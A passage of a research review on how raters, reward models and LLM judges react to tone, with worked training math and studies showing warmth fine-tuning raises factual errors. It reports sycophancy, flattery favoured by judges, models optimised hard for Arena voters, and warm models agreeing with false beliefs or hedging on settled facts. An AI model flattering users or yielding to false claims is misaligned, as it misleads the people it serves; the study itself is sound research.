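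Raters penalized evasiveness in all three collections of assistant replies. Cautious, noncommittal framing lost replies 21 points on Chatbot Arena, and refusing lost them 31. Expressing uncertainty instead of answering lost them 14 points in HH-RLHF and 10 in PRISM. Refusals and disclaimers tend to be formal, so a user who reads "I am unable to assist with that request" may call the model too formal when the real grievance is the lack of help. Some of the refusals that Arena voters disliked were right, since the winning replies often contained the harmful material that the other model had declined to write.

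These figures are correlations, and the short descriptions don't fully capture the features they label. The correlations show what a reward model could learn from the votes, whether or not the raters had those features in mind.

### Polite, formal and friendly at once

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured politeness, formality and friendliness separately. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label which reply in each pair had more of a trait, then compared those labels with the raters' choices. Their "strength" score runs from −1 to 1. It takes how often raters chose the reply with more of the trait, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and multiplies it by the share of pairs in which the trait differed. In PRISM, 58% of pairs differed in politeness, and raters chose the more polite reply in about 63% of those. That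 63% rescales to 0.26, so the strength is 0.26 × 0.58, or 0.15.

The table includes MultiPref, a collection in which both experts and non-experts compared replies.

| The reply is more… | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| formal | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| casual | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| friendly | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| empathetic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
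| enthusiastic | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

PRISM's raters favoured replies that were more formal and also replies that were friendlier and more empathetic, while enthusiasm barely raised ratings. This fits with warmth and formality being separate traits, and it suggests that a kind, fairly formal reply does well on contentious subjects.

It also seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found PRISM's preferred replies less warm. But they scored only the opening of each reply, while Gemini judged the whole reply. Some of the apparent reward for politeness may also be a reward for length. PRISM's raters favoured longer replies (0.26), which have more room for both courtesies and formal vocabulary, and Findeis and colleagues did not hold length constant as Movva and colleagues did.

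These traits hardly affected votes on Chatbot Arena from June to August 2024. Less human-like replies did slightly better in the 2023 votes, as did cheerful ones in the 2025 analysis. Arena voters may have come to like expressive replies more over those two years, or the better models may have become more expressive. The three analyses used different measures, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

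A language model's tone labels are also less reliable than they look. In a comparison by Findeis and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies as clearly more polite than GPT-4o's (0.47), but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same replies as less polite (−0.22). Small differences in the table could therefore change with another labeller. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo took the place of a human rater and rewarded formal language more than the people did.

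Findeis and colleagues also compared the experimental Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena with the public version. The Arena version was more enthusiastic in almost every pair (0.95) and used less formal language (−0.37). The comparison doesn't show how the difference arose, but the gap is far larger than the slight preference for enthusiasm in the 2024 votes would justify. A developer would get roughly this result by optimizing for that weak preference as hard as possible.

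### Engagement, substance and flattery

Chatbot Arena's visitors choose to be there, and many come to test models. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs a study called HUMAINE with a broader sample of people in the United Kingdom and the United States. An earlier report on it, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), says the study recruited 23,404 people across 22 groups defined by location, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants talk to two unnamed models about something that matters to them, compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and then name an overall winner.

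Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and about 50,000 decisive votes up to June 2026. A language model scored features of each conversation, and Prolific estimated how much each feature raised the odds of winning. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The odds ratios below are for an advantage of one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference, and are adjusted for each model's overall strength.

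| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of winning if the replies are otherwise equal |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the user | 1.31 | 57% |
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.28 | 56% |
| Attention to the user's own situation | 1.21 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 1.12 | 53% |
| Greater length | 0.96 | 49% |
| Better-calibrated confidence | 0.91 | 48% |

Without the adjustment for model strength, the odds ratio for sycophancy was higher, at 1.33. Prolific estimates that about 60% of that effect came from differences between models rather than flattery. This is the same confounding as in the made-up case above, but in real votes. A reward model trained on raw votes would reward flattery more than twice as much as raters actually value it.

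The remaining effect is modest but real. Sycophancy was almost unrelated to whether the reply achieved the user's goal, so raters were rewarding the sycophancy itself. They also slightly penalised replies whose confidence matched the evidence.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored well for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finished in the bottom half for overall preference. Prolific describes them as "careful and clinical" and says that people prefer a reply that "feels alive". This is the best evidence here that a cold manner loses votes. But Prolific also says that engagement separates the best models from the rest, while tone seldom does. Its measure of engagement is distinct from agreeableness and still mattered once substance was held constant (1.23). A clinical reply could therefore improve more by addressing the details of the user's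 case than by opening with a compliment.

In about 17% of decisive votes, participants chose a model overall despite rating it worse on at least one of the four dimensions. Votes in which they trusted the other model more clustered in health, law, relationships and religion. In another recurring pattern, participants chose the friendlier reply even though it had accomplished less. Prolific's participants rewarded substance far more often than surface appeal, but style could decide the vote when two replies were equally useful.

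### Who the raters are

There is only weak evidence that age or gender predicts the tone a person wants. Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in PRISM by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. In Prolific's data, age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in people's judgments.

Small tendencies can still add up across a large group. Models with a strong style, such as Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models, ranked three or four places higher in the UK than in the US. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship, which Prolific considers heavier on substance, did better in the US. These differences matter for a leaderboard but would hardly help an assistant predict what an individual British user wants.

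Gender differences are clearer when people describe the AI they want than when they choose between replies. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), men were less likely than women to ask for politeness or for a group of qualities that combined helpfulness, friendship and love. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference between men and women in how style affected their task success or satisfaction. The friendly style seemed to help women somewhat more, but the study wasn't designed to test this. The paper recommends letting users choose a style instead of inferring one from their gender.

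The evidence on formality is similar. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people set a live chatbot's formality. On average, they chose a level between informal and moderately formal. Their choices varied with the application, but gender, age and job role did not predict them.

### Which register wins, and when

The setting predicts the preferred register better than the rater's background. Forum readers reward slang and jokes. People discussing abortion or religion want a neutral, polite and fairly formal reply that still engages with the question. Annotators judging an assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness like ordinary courtesy without jokes. Visitors to Chatbot Arena lean towards upbeat replies and, in more recent data, informal ones, though they care more about length and formatting. A friendly answer is the sensible choice for a plain greeting,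 though the evidence is thin.

Developers who train on several collections at once can lose these distinctions. If the effect of informality is +7 points in one half of the data and −9 in the other, the average is −1, which describes neither half. A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle learn to score a formal tone higher for abortion and a casual one higher for film trivia, but only if the training pairs include both tones for both kinds of prompt.

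Many of the reply pairs that raters compare differ little in tone. Movva and colleagues point to Community Alignment, a large collection in which a single model wrote all the candidate replies and was told to vary the values they expressed. The replies differed in what they recommended but had much the same style, so raters' votes couldn't show which tone they would have preferred.

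## When automated judges and users want different tones

Both kinds of automated judge, reward models and prompted language models, are biased about tone. Judges favour formality by marking down casual essays and rewarding jargon more than people do. But prompted judges also choose flattering replies far more often than people do, and it is much less clear how they treat ordinary warmth.

### Casual language, jargon and dialect

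The most direct test of casual language used students' answers rather than assistants' replies. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, divided equally among mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three separate versions, one with grammatical errors, one in casual language and one in phrasing typical of a non-native speaker. Two open models, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every version from 1 to 10 after being told to judge only the content and not to penalise informal language.

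In essays, casual language still lowered scores by 1.90 points with LLaMA and 1.20 with Qwen, several times as much as grammatical errors did (0.60 and 0.30). In mathematics and programming it made no significant difference, even in an answer that began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Style has more room to affect an essay's grade because there is no single correct answer to check. Some of the penalty may be fair, since an argument in slang can be less clear or less persuasive. Jadhav and colleagues assigned one human score per question, so we don't know how much a human grader would have deducted for the slang.

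*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and reward-model preferences on the same texts. It used a language model to rewrite replies, exaggerating one feature at a time, such as jargon. In its illustration, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. On average, four reward models disagreed with that majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, so they predicted people's preferences about jargon no better than chance.

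The reward models probably learned to favour jargon from a slight preference for it in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Technical terms often accompany real expertise in ordinary replies, so annotators may have been rewarding the expertise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon without changing anything else, people liked the replies less, but the reward models still favoured them.

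An older comparison found that a prompted judge, GPT-4-Turbo, tended to reject casual wording in some kinds of reply. For *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 32 language models choose between pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how much each of 29 properties affected the models' choices and those of the site's users. Informal expressions were among GPT-4-Turbo's three least favoured properties in creative writing, in answers to unsafe requests, and in answers to questions that contained a mistake or bias. In advice, however, its bottom three included complex words and sentences. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have favoured plain standard English more than formality itself.

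Judges may also treat dialect as a departure from the standard. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English. Dialect is different from register, since people can be formal or casual in either variety. Mire and colleagues used grammar and pronunciation rules to translate 1,843 benchmark items into African American Language, and all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher. Even when the user wrote in African American Language, all of them preferred a mainstream reply to one that matched the user's dialect.

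The translation rules may have exaggerated this effect. On texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. It is also unclear whether a judge should reward replies that match the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot using standard English as more trustworthy and better suited to its role than one using their dialect.

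### Cheerfulness, friendliness and flattery

Recent language-model judges react strongly to emotional tone. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five 2026 models as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 150 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones.

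The median judge kept its original verdict in only 56% of cases when the better answer was made cheerful, compared with 98% when the worse answer was. These judges were therefore penalising cheerfulness, since favouring it would have moved their verdicts towards the worse answer in the second case. They penalised sadness and anger more, with the median judge keeping its verdict in 25% of cases when the better answer was made sad and 20% when it was made angry.

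LMArena found the opposite among its voters, who somewhat favoured upbeat replies, but they asked about all kinds of subjects, not only mathematics. Lukassen and colleagues also did not collect human verdicts on the rewritten answers. The original answers differed only in clarity, so if a rewrite made the better one slightly harder to follow, a judge could have been right to reverse the ranking. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which also suggests that some rewrites changed more than the tone.

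This design may explain why tone affected the judging of mathematics answers here but had almost no effect in the study by Jadhav and colleagues. A judge that must choose between two correct answers has little except presentation on which to base the choice. The graders in the Jadhav study scored one correct answer at a time and gave most answers nearly full marks.

The evidence on friendliness is older and more limited. In the conversations that Li and colleagues studied, which included small talk and questions about values, friendliness was among the three properties that users rewarded most, while politeness was among the three they rewarded least. GPT-4-Turbo's top three were the absence of severe errors, rich information and the absence of moderate errors. Showing empathy was in its bottom three for everyday tasks and factual questions. The instructions may have contributed, because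 a judge asked which response "better addresses the user's query" could reasonably take that as a question about content.

Reward models may give higher scores to superficial signs of enthusiasm. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a preference for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among their known biases. They may also score replies higher for sounding like a particular model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how typical a reply was of one model compared with others, and how closely this tracked reward scores. On average, typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in how replies ranked, but with some individual models it accounted for 4–16%. A developer could therefore copy another model's tone without anyone asking for it.

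Flattery is the clearest case of judges favouring a warm-sounding reply more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies to agree with users excessively and to praise them, for example for an "insightful question". The prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but despite this similar overall rate, they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs.

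None of these studies gave judges and ordinary users warm and cold versions of the same reply and compared their choices. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, came closest on the judges' side. They had GPT-4o write replies to questions about values and varied their warmth, length, reading difficulty and confidence. They report that six judges leaned towards long and confident replies by default. But their "users" were constructed profiles, so the study doesn't show which tone real users would have chosen.

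### How training turns a mismatch into a new default

If a judge's taste in tone differs from users' taste, training follows the judge. The standard set-up, with its penalty for moving away from the old model, looks for the version that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, old model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the old ones, and β is again the weight of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution. Write p₀(y) for the old probability of reply y and r(y) for its reward, and define

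p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any candidate model p, the objective can then be rearranged as

β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when p and p* are identical, so p* is the best possible model. Z cancels out in the ratio of two replies' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by e^((A's reward − B's reward)/β).

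Suppose every reply comes in two versions with the same content, one warm and casual and the other cool and formal. The old model writes each version half the time. Users prefer the warm version in 60% of comparisons, but the judge prefers the formal one in 60%. A reward model that reproduces the judge's choices gives the formal version an extra ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Training then gives these results:

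| β | Warm replies after training | New model's win rate with the judge | New model's win rate with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 54.8% | 45.2% |

The win rates compare a randomly drawn reply from the new model with one from the old. When β is 0.1, the new reply is formal and the old one warm in 49.1% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 0.9%. In the other 50%, the tones match and each reply wins half the time. The judge prefers the formal reply 60% of the time when the tones differ, so its win rate for the new model is 0.491 × 0.6 + 0.009 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 54.8%. Users prefer the warm reply 60% of the time in those pairs, so their win rate for the new model is 45.2%.

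A rate of 45.2% is a small loss overall, but it can hide a large one for some people. Suppose that 60% of users always want the warm version and the rest always the formal one. Users who want warmth used to get it half the time and now get it less than 2% of the time. They prefer the new model in only 26% of comparisons, while the others prefer it in 74%.

The size of the shift depends on how the developer turns verdicts into rewards. If the reward is the judge's probability of choosing each version, 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, the rewards differ by 0.2, and 12% of replies stay warm when β is 0.1. Lukassen and colleagues raise a related concern about training on such probabilities. They also tested typed decision models, judges that return a probability for each option without writing any text, and found that changes in emotional tone often moved these probabilities by more than 0.10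 without changing the verdict. A test that counts only changed verdicts would miss those shifts, but they would still affect a model trained on the probabilities.

### Why the developer may not notice

A developer who evaluates the new model with the same judge that trained it will see progress. In the example, the new model's win rate is 54.8% by the judge's ratings, and more training raises that figure while lowering the win rate among users.

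Improvements in content can hide the loss even from a developer who also asks users which model they prefer. Suppose the same update makes answers more accurate, so that users and the judge would both prefer the new model in 60% of comparisons if tone were unchanged. If the effects of content and tone add on the log-odds scale, the formal shift at a β of 0.1 lowers the new model's win rate among users to 55% and raises its win rate with the judge to 64%. Users and the judge both still favor the new model overall, so the developer has little reason to suspect that its tone lowered its win rate among users by five percentage points.

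Li and colleagues showed that a judge's score can reflect the judge's preferences as well as a model's ability. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to display the three properties that GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured most for each type of request. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the win rate against ordinary GPT-4-Turbo replies rose from 50% to 82%. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, tailoring replies to its preferences raised the rate to only 50.8%, but using its three least favoured properties cut the rate to 22%. Many of these properties concerned content, so the experiment doesn't isolate tone.

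The opposite mismatch, in which the judge prefers flattery more than users do, produces a flattering model. Suppose a judge chooses the flattering version of a reply 80% of the time, in line with the prompted judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, while users are indifferent. The reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 1% of the old model's replies flatter people, training raises the share to 4% when β is 1, to 14% when β is 0.5, and to over 99.9% when β is 0.1. Users' votes would not reveal this change, because indifferent users split evenly between the old and new models. A judge can therefore push a model towards flattery even if users never reward it, although OpenAI partly blamed users' own ratings for the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

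### Calibrating the judge on user votes

The obvious remedy is to adjust the judge to match users' votes. A developer can write pairs of replies that differ only in tone, show them to both users and the judge, and compare the results. In the example, users' log-odds for the warm version are 0.405 and the judge's are −0.405, so adding 0.81 to the reward for warm replies would make the two match.

Measuring human preferences precisely takes more votes than most of these studies collected. With 100 pairs, a measured preference of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from indifference. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 3 points. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared judges with just two human annotators on formatting. Shown 30 pairs with the same content, the annotators preferred the version with headings, bullets and similar formatting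 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. With so few human votes, a judge at 73% may not differ from these annotators, though one at 97% clearly does.

Calibrating the judge also doesn't stop training from amplifying the preference. Training with a judge that matches users' 60% preference for warmth still makes nearly all replies warm when β is 0.1, and the warm share ends up at 60% only when β is 1. A developer who wants to keep some variety has to limit how strongly training pushes tone, as well as correct the direction of the push.

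Retraining a reward model can also overcorrect. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, such as jargon, added the feature to the losing reply, and trained reward models to keep preferring the original winner. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across the five features, with almost no change on a general benchmark. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattering replies less often than people did and the training widened the gap. The method teaches a reward model to always penalize the feature, which may be right for pointless jargon, but formality suits some users and questions.

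A judge could instead receive a description of the user. Ghate and colleagues gave judges profiles containing about 200 statements about a person's values and four about preferred style. Even the best judges chose the reply that fitted the profile less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when they received only the relevant statements. So a developer should give the judge only the relevant preference. Such descriptions don't help in choosing a default, which is for people who have stated no preference. They also carry a risk, because the judges tended to follow the preferred style when it favored one reply and the person's values favored the other.

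### Controlling for style and scoring tone separately

Another approach is to remove the effect of style from the judge's score. LMArena does this for its rankings by including length, formatting and tone in a regression. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a correction that works when the reward model scores a reply, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. The correction targets biases related to features such as length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

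A program can count all of those but not warmth, so a developer would need another model to label warmth. Gemini and Claude, however, have given opposite answers about which of two models is more polite. A perfect correction would also remove users' real preferences. In the example, it would leave the warm share at 50%, so training would leave the tone unchanged instead of moving it in the wrong direction. That may still be the better outcome when a developer has few votes on tone.

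Telling the judge to ignore tone is cheaper but unreliable. Jadhav and colleagues told their graders not to penalise informal language, but the instruction appeared to have little effect on essays. Soumik tested nine ways of improving prompted judges. The best low-cost method combined a scoring guide, step-by-step analysis and a second comparison with the replies in reverse order. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points. Soumik measured overall agreement, so the gain doesn't show that style influenced the judge less. Reversing the order can't remove a tone bias, because each reply keeps its tone in either position.

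Developers can test such corrections on pairs in which the worse reply has the style that judges tend to favor. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the better reply always has the plainer style, along with 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which users voted against the longer or more heavily formatted reply. A judge that is easily swayed by style does badly on these tests. But a judge that always chose the plainer reply would get a perfect score on the first benchmark, so a fair test of tone also needs pairs in which users preferred the more formal reply and pairs in which they preferred the warmer one.

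Scoring content and tone separately would make a change in tone visible. The developer could check facts and code with tests or reference answers, and use a second score only for tone. The reward for tone should peak at a target, such as 5 on a 7-point warmth scale, because if it keeps rising with warmth, training will keep adding warmth.

It is hard to keep tone out of the content score. Lukassen and colleagues asked typed decision models six separate questions about each pair of replies, on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Emotional tone still biased all eight models. The researchers averaged the six probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether tone affected the answers to the accuracy question less. A developer could instead rewrite both replies in the same neutral style before judging their content, although the rewriting might add or remove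 something important.

### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that differ between judges but not a preference they share, and a majority vote can strengthen that preference. If three judges each prefer the formal version 60% of the time and their choices are independent, the majority prefers it about 65% of the time.

Automated judges are far from independent on tone. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of 2026 language models, when an emotional rewrite changed one model's verdict, it changed a second model's verdict on the same pair in 81% of cases, compared with only 10% when the first model's verdict held. The rewrites may have caused some of this agreement by making answers less clear. Either way, a unanimous panel would be weak evidence that users agree with it.

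*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how 151 people and a panel of three AI judges rated the behavior of 25 models on five traits, such as caution and boldness. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none rated models from its own developer. The panel's ratings and people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.51. Some of the gap comes from noise, since people disagreed among themselves. But the panel's verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the panel mostly measured length, while people also responded to something else.

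Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. On a trait close to being a helpful, engaged assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the panel remained after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Language models may apply a common standard for a good assistant that users only partly share. Contreras treats this as suggestive because it rests on one test with 25 models, but agreement among judges could never rule out the possibility.

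### Testing with users

A randomised live test, or a blind comparison of replies from the old and new models, avoids the mismatch by measuring users' preferences instead of the judge's. But users' ratings have their own weaknesses.

People rate a model partly by what they expected of it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people each did three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. An introduction beforehand described the model accurately or as a stronger or weaker one. People who expected a stronger model rated it higher at the start, and the gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. Changes in people's impressions were predicted by whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, but not by how well they did on the tasks.

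In a randomised test, both groups can get the same introduction, so its effect should largely cancel out. The effect won't cancel out if the developer announces a "warmer" model and then compares ratings from before and after the launch.

Users are also less likely than a good automated judge to penalise errors. Li and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, users would choose the reply with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4-Turbo. For moderate errors, the figures were 52% and 58%. A developer who relied only on users' choices to get the tone right could end up with a less accurate model. It makes more sense to check the content first, then ask users to choose between replies that differ only in tone.

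That test would take little effort, since a developer would need only about 850 user comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 45.2% in the worked example. More comparisons would not help detect the flattery in the other example, because those users were indifferent to it. To catch it, the developer has to check whether the model's praise and agreement are justified, whatever users or judges think of the tone.

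## What training for warmth does to accuracy

In an experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models retrained on friendlier replies got more facts wrong. Error rates rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by more when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. A later study found similar losses in accuracy after training on the same kind of conversations without making the replies warmer, so part of the rise may come from the retraining itself.

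### How the experiment worked

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Ibrahim and colleagues removed unsuitable material and sorted the rest into six kinds of request, such as factual, creative and advice. They sampled each kind equally, which left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, instructing it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy.

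The researchers trained five models on the resulting data: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They compared each original model with the version trained on two passes through the data.

The test questions came from four collections. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedQA contains medical exam questions, and Disinfo tests whether models promote conspiracy theories. The researchers used 500 questions from each of the first three and 125 prompts from Disinfo, and reworded the MedQA questions to be about a relative. GPT-4o marked the models' free-text answers, and people marked a sample as a check.

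Each question also appeared in versions with an added sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the model or what was at stake. In half of all versions, the user stated a false belief. The analysis covered almost 440,000 answers.

In some of the errors, the warm models agreed outright with a false claim, while in others they evasively treated a settled question as open to debate. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example of the second kind. Asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, an original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model said it was important to acknowledge "lots of differing opinions", although the user hadn't expressed any doubt.

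### How much accuracy the models lost

For unmodified questions, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA, a simple average of 6.8 points. Ibrahim and colleagues usually cite 7.43, which comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tasks. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and on average the rise was 60% of the original rate.

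The gap between warm and original models varied with what the user's message added:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model (all kinds) | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| An emotion (all kinds) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
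| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap, so the emotional effect is mostly about sadness.

Training for warmth raised error rates by about 11 points when users stated a false belief and by about 7 points when they expressed no belief. The increase in sycophancy is therefore only the difference, about 4 points. Users' sadness widened the gap by a similar amount.

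Most of these averages are below the rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, and the highest are near the bottom of that range. The paper doesn't show how it arrived at this range, which probably describes individual models under particular conditions. Its chart of changes by model and condition has a scale marked up to 25 points for Qwen 32B, 10 for Llama 70B and 6 for GPT-4o. For an ordinary factual question, 7 points is a better estimate than 10 to 30, which is closer to a range of bad cases.

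Rocher and colleagues add to the confusion by writing in their press release that warm models made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would raise that to 22%, but an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 30%.

### Ruling out other explanations

To check whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to tone, Ibrahim and colleagues gave them two standard tests, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The researchers concluded that the training hadn't made the models less capable in general but had changed how they balanced accuracy against other aims in open conversation. A multiple-choice test like MMLU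 leaves little room to soften an answer, which may be why the problem didn't show up there.

Reply length explains little of the effect. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original replies 877, and the error rate tended to fall by 0.32 points for each additional 100 characters. The 143-character difference therefore accounts for only about half a point. After adjusting for length, the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points.

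The most important control was cold fine-tuning. The researchers had the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this control for only Qwen and Llama. Adding GPT-4o helps, but its cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate than its warm training, and a lower rate is less likely to damage a model whatever the tone.

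Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompt, without changing the three models' weights. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, when prompts included false beliefs.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Cold fine-tuning shows that a model can be trained this way without losing accuracy. It doesn't isolate the effect of training on the conversations themselves, because the cold rewriting also changed the replies. Making the replies direct and concise may have helped the models answer factual questions, and so masked any damage from the rest of the training.

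Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing comparison in October. They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions. One kept the original replies, and another used replies rewritten with the warmth instructions from the Ibrahim study. The third fitted the tone to the question: direct for facts, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medicine and other high-stakes subjects, and warm for emotional support. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on each version. Averaged over the three models, the scores changed as follows:

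| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone fitted to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (points) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA (points) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA (points) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Empathy in counselling replies (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.38 |

The models trained on warm replies lost about as much accuracy as those trained on unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the long conversations in ShareGPT and the short factual questions in the tests. The replies also came from early versions of ChatGPT, so newer models may have become worse by imitating them.

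This seriously challenges the *Nature* result but doesn't overturn it. The TruthfulQA and MedQA tests were multiple choice, and the warm models in the Ibrahim study had also stayed accurate on a multiple-choice test. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which may have done enough general damage to hide any harm from warmth. Their sycophancy test asked for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research after the user had stated a view. The untrained models already sided with the user about 94–96% of the time, so the test had almost no room to show an increase.

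In their second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. Warm training on these lowered accuracy on the three factual tests by only 0.6 points on average, which they take as evidence that the mismatch had caused most of the damage. However, the examples included practice questions for MedQA, and the training barely changed the models' empathy scores for counselling replies, so the result doesn't show that models can become warmer without losing accuracy. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell in all three warm models, by 15 points on average, but rose by 2 points when the tone was fitted to the question. Uniform warmth may therefore have made the models less willing to say what they believed, even though they knew about as much. In the ShareGPT experiment, however, the warm models did better on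 MASK than those trained on unaltered replies.

Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore probably accounts for part of the 7.43 points, but we can't tell how much. To find out, researchers would have to train the same models on warm, cold and unaltered replies, then ask them free-text questions with and without false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report a version trained on unaltered replies, and Shi and colleagues didn't train a cold one.

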